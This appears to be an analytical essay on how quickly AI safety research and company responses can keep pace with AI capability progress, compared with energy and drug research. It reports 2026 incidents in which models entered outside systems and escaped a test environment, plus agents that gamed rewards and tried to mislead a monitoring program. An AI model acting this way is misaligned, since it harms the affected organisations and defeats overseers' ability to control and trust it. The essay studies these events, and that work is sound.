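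The gains in safety were smaller than the gains in usefulness. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the user asked it to be respectful, but it was no better on tests of social bias. Some critics think the technique did harm overall because it made chatbots profitable and sped up the race to build stronger ones. Christiano replied in 2023 that the speed-up was probably modest. In any case, a safety technique that customers would not pay for may not reach users within a year.

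### Two research programmes

OpenAI's Superalignment team produced its first important result quickly but did not last. OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The plan relied on building AI systems that do safety research.

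The team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in December 2023, five months after the announcement. The researchers tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger system, as humans would have to do with superhuman AI. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2 answer questions, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those answers, mistakes included. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model. With an additional technique, it came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, but the results were much poorer when the researchers trained reward models this way.

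OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 (BTW Media, *OpenAI collaborates with US AI Safety Institute for early safety testing*), little more than ten months into its planned four years. Both of its leaders left that month, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI still published the team's work on reading the internal workings of GPT-4 in June 2024.

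A funder should therefore allow for the chance that a programme ends early. If a sponsor has a one-in-five chance of losing interest each year, a one-year project has an 80 per cent chance of finishing, but a four-year project has only a 41 per cent chance ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). The energy and drug studies mostly leave this risk out, because they start from money that governments actually spent.

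The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, took almost seven months to go from its first funding call to announcing awards. (Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to give AI systems the intended goals.) The institute opened the call on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By the time it announced awards to 60 projects in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million. Most of the funded research could not begin until after the awards.

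A project that started in March 2026 would have had nine months by December, which is long enough for an early paper but too short to show whether any company will use the method. A funder who counts only from the award will also leave out the first seven months of the lag.

### Training new researchers

The supply of trained people also limits how quickly funding can produce research. A doctorate in computer science usually takes five or six years in the United States, but people who already know machine learning have shorter routes. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, lasts about three months, and some participants stay for another six months or more. Someone with the right background can produce supervised work within a year, but learning to choose good research questions and supervise others probably takes several more years.

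This resembles what Dugoua and Gerarden found in clean energy, where established inventors responded within a year and newcomers took longer. AI safety has fewer established researchers. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's estimate that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety, while more than 20,000 work on building AGI. The first number depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher and is probably too low. Even if the true figure is several times higher, a sudden doubling of grants would soon fund more work than qualified people could supervise.

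### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. Both companies responded within weeks, but some of the work often linked to the incidents had begun earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Starts to move about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
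| 30 July | Anthropic | Discloses three incidents |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces a pause in frontier training |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Reports new safeguards and says most of its paused training has resumed |
| 9 September | Anthropic | Publishes its findings on four incidents |
| 12 September | Both | Pledge to embed outside evaluators |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Pauses training of its most capable models after a new incident |
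| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes that training |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announces that a METR team has begun to get employee-like access |
| 16 November | OpenAI | Announces agreements with four outside assessors |

Anthropic decided to reassign the 150 engineers before the July incidents. Its post about those incidents, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dates the decision to early April, when the security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* also places the move in an earlier company-wide push. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

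Anthropic could move this fast because a product engineer can do much of this work without years of retraining, so the move is only weak evidence of how fast a company could staff a programme of alignment research. It also doesn't show how long a company takes to respond to an incident, because Anthropic was acting on a danger it expected, as drug companies do when they prepare for an ageing population.

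The reassignment also didn't prevent the July incidents. According to Anthropic, the push had overlooked evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, especially those run by outside partners. The incidents happened in these partner-run tests. Anyone judging by the number of reassigned engineers in June would have thought the company had become much safer, while an important gap was still open.

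OpenAI's August response did follow an incident. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason: early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. That evidence alone might have led OpenAI to slow down.

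### How long the findings took

A company can't respond to an incident until it notices it, which can take months. A disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents in July, and it reported three by the end of the month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which had happened in January. The search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it, and staff found those transcripts in August, some seven months after the incident, while preparing material for METR.

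Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had its Claude models review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other incident as serious. It published the full assessment only 41 days after the first disclosure, and people could not have read that many transcripts in that time without AI. But the earlier count of three was wrong, so a finding produced within days of an incident needs checking.

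Anthropic also tested its suspicion that its models had learned bad habits from flawed training exercises that rewarded cheating. Researchers trained a model on 80 such exercises, and in simulations it behaved much worse than the company's released models. This is good evidence that flawed exercises can cause dangerous behaviour, though it doesn't prove that they caused the July incidents.

That experiment drew on work from before the summer. In April, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the exercises for problems, which it had to fix before using them again. Outside reviewers had also started before the summer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external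 testing* (2025) describes earlier outside tests. The quick findings of August and September resemble the quick vaccine trials that Finkelstein studied, which relied on candidates that companies already had.

### What changed in the systems

The quickest changes were to the safeguards around the models. By 31 August, a month after its disclosure, Anthropic had built a program that blocks a model's attempts to leave its test environment and alerts a person. It had also paused the riskier parts of training for several weeks and added a similar program to them, though some were still on hold.

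OpenAI had made changes of this kind before August. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways earlier tests had not caught. Staff then used those failures to write new tests and improve monitoring.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and restarted. This shows that a company can find and repair faults in under two weeks when it can't resume training until it does, but not that the repairs were sufficient, which few outsiders could judge. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood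 Research, another nonprofit, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

A software fix protects people only after someone releases it and users install it. One of the flaws that OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until after OpenAI reported the flaw. For about eight months, anyone who used the published version still had the flaw.

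By November, OpenAI had made wider changes to how it trained and released models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a model is the fastest way to change what the public uses, because it needs no new research, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

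Some of the new rules were still plans. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing a frontier training run. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework.

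Changing a model's behaviour usually takes longer. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier version. It could do this because staff caught the problem before training ended. Once a model is on the market, users usually have to wait for a new version to get a fix. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports an Anthropic test in which newer Claude models used forbidden resources much less often than Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved in the summer's incidents. The improvement is encouraging, but Anthropic ran the test itself in artificial conditions, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the summer's work, from earlier repairs or from the models' general progress.

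### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, as part of a wider call to slow AI development to gain time for safety work. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These evaluators can't make a model safer directly, but they can find faults that the company has missed or would prefer not to publish.

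Anthropic took 33 days to begin giving METR employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that this access had started and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can redact certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

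Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

OpenAI took 65 days to announce agreements, and they cover less than Altman had promised. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of this type, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests.

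The assessors' access is limited in time and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a four-month pilot with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announces a six-week pilot. A safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

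thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The company also has some control over what they publish. For instance, Apollo can't report what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say that OpenAI refused. These are serious limits, and critics are right that this is not employee-like access. It is still more than OpenAI had offered before the summer.

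In October, around the time of the negotiations, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, formal access will produce fewer findings.

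Companies can sign agreements to give outside evaluators access, but the evaluators also need better testing methods, which require research. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are often a poor guide to how a system will behave in other settings, and that testing gets harder as systems act more independently.

By the end of November, the pledges had led to access and contracts, but apparently not yet to a published finding. If the pilots began when they were announced, Transluce's would end around Christmas and Apollo's in mid-March 2027. METR published three reports on Anthropic in October and November, but they came from earlier arrangements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report,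 and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. An Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) said that the 11-week study of how much AI speeds up the company's research began well before the September pledge and is separate from it.

The third report shows that a careful review can lag behind AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. By the time METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express.

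## AI systems that do safety research

When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023, AI systems that do safety research were only a plan. By 2026 several groups had built early versions. If such systems can do in days what takes people months, the research lag could be much shorter in AI safety than in energy or medicine. Part of the response lag could shrink too, because an AI company can assign copies of a model to a new problem with a written instruction, while a firm that wants more solar inventions may have to train engineers.

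### Training out ten known faults

In August, Anthropic published a large test of this idea, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to train faults out of other language models. An agent here is a language model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.

They chose ten faults that public benchmarks (standard tests with a score) already measure. Three are deception, sycophancy (dropping a true answer because the user disagrees), and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). The other seven are obeying instructions hidden in a document, seeking power, making claims that a source doesn't support, social bias, revealing private information, gaming a measure of success, and hiding uncertainty.

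For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one specialised chip. A separate program scored the model and posted the result where all five agents could see it, and then the agent tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train the small model to copy a stronger one.

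The score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that answered honestly 40 per cent of the time before training and 85 per cent afterwards has closed 75 per cent of the gap to 100 per cent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved.

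According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Most of the agents' methods were refinements of published ones, much as Finkelstein's vaccine makers mostly worked from existing candidates. On sycophancy, for example, 98 per cent of the proposals used the same known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

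### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

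Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. If the researchers could have run their methods even once, they would probably have noticed such failures and changed the methods. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so its score was partly luck.

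Anthropic's chart for deception exaggerates the agents' lead over humans. It shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and humans closing 20 per cent, but it compares the agents' best methods with the average of six human proposals. In the accompanying text, Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal.

The agents' main advantage was that they could make many attempts cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues suggest having people build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. Results did not differ measurably between 30 runs that began from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

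In another test, the somewhat weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's safety training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This result is the most relevant to the research lag because it involves a model that people use. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of simulated audit that produced the score, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement survives further training on other tasks.

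Some agents cheated. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that approved methods. No flagged attempt became a reported result, but the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

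### Two questions without a score

Chen and colleagues' agents could always see whether their last attempt had helped. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage. They gave agents running on the same model, Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the leading AI conference NeurIPS. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, which is close to safety research. The other was how to detect changes in tables of data that could mislead a model.

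Each agent had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their surveys of earlier research impressed the authors. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

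The agents failed at deciding what to do next. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on data they had picked or made up themselves. They asked AI reviewers for comments, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. But the agents responded by adding caveats to weak findings instead of redesigning the research, and each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

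Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to Claude, though newer models may do better. One of the minor findings in the agents' favour was an unexpected result about which kinds of bad behaviour spread after narrow training.

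The same model did well on one kind of task and badly on the other, probably in large part because only the first came with a score. Like a surrogate endpoint in a cancer trial, an agent's benchmark is useful only if it predicts the outcome people care about.

### How much faster AI research has become

Neither experiment measures how much AI speeds up research as a whole. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work Claude leads rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its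 own.

These ratings come from Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate Claude model assign the level. If that model was too generous, the figure is too high. The index also measures who does the work rather than how long it takes, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while the other tasks still determine how fast research goes.

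Anthropic estimated a smaller overall effect than one might expect from the index. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup doesn't contradict this, since METR did not attribute all of the speedup to AI. Globaia, which summarises the study, adds that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where an AI system can most easily tell whether it is improving.

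People disagree about how much gains in individual researchers' output speed up overall progress. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure and standard economic assumptions to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. But progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' output doesn't double the pace of progress.

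Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times faster to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. METR's later finding, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred that overall progress was 1.7 times as fast, fits Redwood Research's guess better. If overall progress follows a power law in researchers' speed, that pace would require them to work about 3.4 times faster under Redwood Research's guess and about 17 times faster under Anthropic's 40-fold estimate.

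Staff members' reports of their own productivity can't settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and considered it weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

### Why more code brings fewer results

There is better evidence from outside the AI companies on how much of a gain in coding reaches the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, up to agents that work unattended, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes), but they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

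Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. The 30 per cent figure doesn't transfer directly to AI safety, because a software release is not a research result and the data leave out most companies' internal software. But AI companies have the same kind of bottleneck. Human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

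A simple formula shows how such a constraint limits a research project. Suppose the project takes *a* months of work that AI speeds up *s* times and *b* months of work that it doesn't speed up. The total time is

$$T = \frac{a}{s} + b.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *a* is eight months, *b* is four and AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 months instead of 12, so it is only 2.5 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the four months of other work, so the project could be at most three times faster.

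At this point, better tools for the first part hardly help. Doubling *s* from 10 to 20 saves 0.4 months, whereas removing a quarter of the slow work saves one month. In safety research, the slow part may include choosing a question that matters, building a test for it, waiting for long experiments and checking the answer. Chen and colleagues' experiment left out much of this work because other people had already built the benchmarks. Its result of a few hours is therefore closer to *a*/*s* than to the length of a whole project.

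The formula may even be too optimistic. If the two parts take equal time, it implies that infinitely fast AI would double output. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means extra code is a poor substitute for extra review. In a one-stage version of their kind of model that gives both inputs equal weight, unlimited code would raise output by only 26 per cent, because $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that more code also gives people more to review, so *b* grows. But *b* would shrink if AI became good enough to take over some of the review.

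### When the deadline moves too

If the deadline stayed 36 months away, the speedup in the example would let a team complete seven projects and half of an eighth by then, instead of three. But AI also speeds up capability research, the work of making AI systems more powerful, which brings the deadline closer.

If capability research runs 2.5 times faster, the progress that would have taken 36 months takes 14.4, and the team can finish three 4.8-month projects, as many as it could without AI. If capability research runs four times faster, the deadline comes after nine months and the team finishes fewer than two.

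| Speed of capability research | Months until the deadline | Projects without AI (12 months each) | Projects with AI (4.8 months each) | Projects with infinitely fast AI (4 months each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 36 | 3 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 1.7 times | 21.2 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 2.5 times | 14.4 | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 9 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

More generally, let *D* be the time to the deadline and *L* the length of a project, both at today's speeds. If safety research becomes *r* times faster and capability research *c* times faster, the number of projects that fit is

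$$\frac{D/c}{L/r} = \frac{D}{L}\cdot\frac{r}{c}.$$

Faster research therefore helps a safety team only if *r* is larger than *c*. If capability research runs 1.7 times faster, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, AI would have to make the first part of the example project about 2.6 times faster for the project to keep up. If capability research ran more than three times faster, no speed-up of that part would be enough.

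Even if AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, a safety programme has time for less research before the deadline if it must wait for something AI doesn't speed up. If a funder takes about seven months to award its grants, as the Alignment Project did, a deadline 36 months away leaves 29 months for research, enough for 2.4 projects of 12 months each. If both kinds of research run 2.5 times faster but the funder doesn't, the deadline arrives in 14.4 months. That leaves 7.4 months for research, enough for only 1.5 projects of 4.8 months each.

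How high *c* could go depends on whether better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this feedback would keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

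Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. $\dot A$ is the rate at which it improves, and *C* is the capability of the models. Each ε is the elasticity of the first quantity with respect to the second. The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and the second measures the help that better models give researchers. Through the two effects together, a 1 per cent rise in *A* has to raise $\dot A$ by more than 1 per cent.

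Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research becomes self-sustaining only if research productivity rises by at least 15 per cent for each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They roughly estimate that it has risen by 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, and they think this rate has been increasing. The loop is therefore probably not yet self-sustaining, but it can still bring a deadline much closer. At 9 per cent per point, a gain of ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive ($1.09^{10} \approx 2.4$).

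Capability research has its own slow parts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of people, data or computing power could weaken the loop. Progress may also come in spurts, if AI quickly improves one component of training but is then held up by another that it can't improve. Their example, in which the costs of two necessary processes add up, has the same form as the project formula.

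### Does safety research gain more from automation?

*Automated Alignment Researchers*, an April 2026 post from Anthropic, asks whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it helps the people building more capable models. It accompanied *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents outperformed human researchers on the Superalignment team's problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision.

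Wen and colleagues argue that a shortage of people holds back alignment research, which has far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. If so, cheap AI labour should help it a lot. Capability research already has many more people and is more likely to run short of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. According to IT之家's report on Anthropic's post, safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. Additional AI researchers would therefore spend less time waiting for chips.

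Anthropic's use of computing power gives some support to this view. According to Mint, in one week of July safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for the company's AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the computing power for the part that AI carried out. Safety teams therefore seem to rely on AI more heavily for their size than capability teams do. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, both figures are conservative, because Anthropic classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. But a single week is little evidence, and a larger share of computing power doesn't guarantee a larger share of useful results.

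*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the main argument on the other side, which is that safety results are harder to check. It argues that honest mistakes could be enough to cause failure, even if the AI systems doing the research don't deliberately sabotage it. Some alignment questions have no clear criterion of success, and people and AI systems may overlook the same errors. A company could then wrongly conclude from a convincing body of research that its next model is safe.

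Capability research also has questions that are hard to check, such as which model design will work best at a large scale. But its mistakes usually become visible, because a model built on a wrong answer does worse on tests or costs more to run. A mistake in safety research can stay hidden until the model does harm, so a careful team has to spend more time checking, which makes *b* larger in the project formula. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. If they are right, AI will help capability research more than safety research.

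Despite their good results, Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could make hundreds of attempts because each took about half an hour of training. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and a researcher would then need many long runs to find it and test a fix.

Automation probably helps safety research more with known faults, where tests exist and labour is scarce, than with showing that a new and more capable system is safe. Progress on known faults has been quick. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, and by August Chen and colleagues had covered ten faults. There is no comparable evidence that AI speeds up the work of showing that a new system is safe. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for safety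 research as a whole, so it is unknown whether safety research is keeping up with capability research.

Companies could also change the ratio deliberately. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an independent auditor verify the figures, and move some computing power from capability research to safety research and to serving customers. In one illustration, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power, while other research, including safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Such a shift would lower *c* and could raise *r*.

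Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a scheme, with a 15 per cent cap and a start in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to put a more durable policy in place. In the example above, an extra year would allow two more safety projects of 4.8 months each.

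## AI-designed drugs and the limits set by trials

AI safety research happens mostly on computers, so AI could in principle speed up most of its steps. But a drug company still has to test a drug on people, however quickly its software designed the molecule. The best-documented AI-designed drug is rentosertib, from the Hong Kong-listed company Insilico Medicine. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Half of patients die within three to four years, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't stop it.

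### Eighteen months to a candidate

The first step is to choose a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico chose one. The company's software combined data from patients' tissue with published papers, grant applications and trial records, then ranked proteins by how promising they looked. Researchers had earlier tested the method by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it picked targets that drug companies took up later.

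The top-ranked protein was TNIK. The lead investigator of rentosertib's trials says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. Ren and colleagues claim only that nobody had studied it as a target for treating this disease. Cancer researchers had already made molecules that block TNIK, and earlier papers had connected it to processes that drive scarring, so the software seems to have found a new use for existing knowledge.

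A second program then ran 30 AI models in parallel to design molecules that fit TNIK's known shape. The first molecules blocked the protein well, but liver tests suggested the body would break them down too quickly, so chemists had to improve them. Insilico made only 78 molecules in total, according to RTTNews, and named its candidate about 18 months after starting to look for a target.

The usual time for this stage is uncertain. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of two and a half to four years, but RTTNews reports a company figure of four and a half. A 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, gives three to five years. AI may therefore have saved from one to three and a half years. The 18-month figure also comes only from Insilico, and another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, advises caution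 for that reason. Outsiders can look up when a trial began but can't easily check when a company started thinking about a target.

### Seven years to phase III

| Step | Rentosertib | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target to named candidate | About 18 months (company figure) | 2.5 to 5 years |
| Named candidate to first tests on people | About 12 months (company figure) | – |
| First safety trials | 2021 to 2023 | Several months for phase I |
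| Phase IIa | June 2023 to August 2024 | Several months to 2 years for phase II |
| Wait for first phase III patient | August 2024 to September 2026 | – |
| Phase III and approval | 3 to 4 years (expected) | 1 to 4 years for phase III alone |

The usual trial lengths are FDA figures, taken from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Insilico gives 30 months for the whole path to human testing, and subtracting its 18 months leaves the 12 months in the second row. The first human trial has a registry number from 2021, so work on the target probably began around 2019.

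The phase IIa trial gave 71 patients in China either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, but also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. In the 18 patients on the highest dose, that volume rose by an average of 98 ml (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 186 ml), according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. In the 17 patients on placebo, it fell by an average of 20 ml (interval −116 to 76 ml).

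The result is promising but could still be chance. The difference between the two groups is about 119 ml. Combining the margins of error in the usual way gives

$$\sqrt{87.5^2 + 95.9^2} \approx 130 \text{ ml},$$

so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −11 to 249 ml. The second review calls the 98 ml a significant improvement over placebo, but it is the change from the patients' own starting point.

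The drug's safety also needs to be tested in a larger trial. AJMC reports that seven patients had serious adverse events at the highest dose, compared with three on placebo, although PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a statement from the hospital that led the trial, reports no serious safety issues. The disease itself makes people very ill, and according to *TechBio 3.0* none of the serious events at that dose was related to the treatment. Still, liver damage was one of the most common reasons patients stopped taking the drug.

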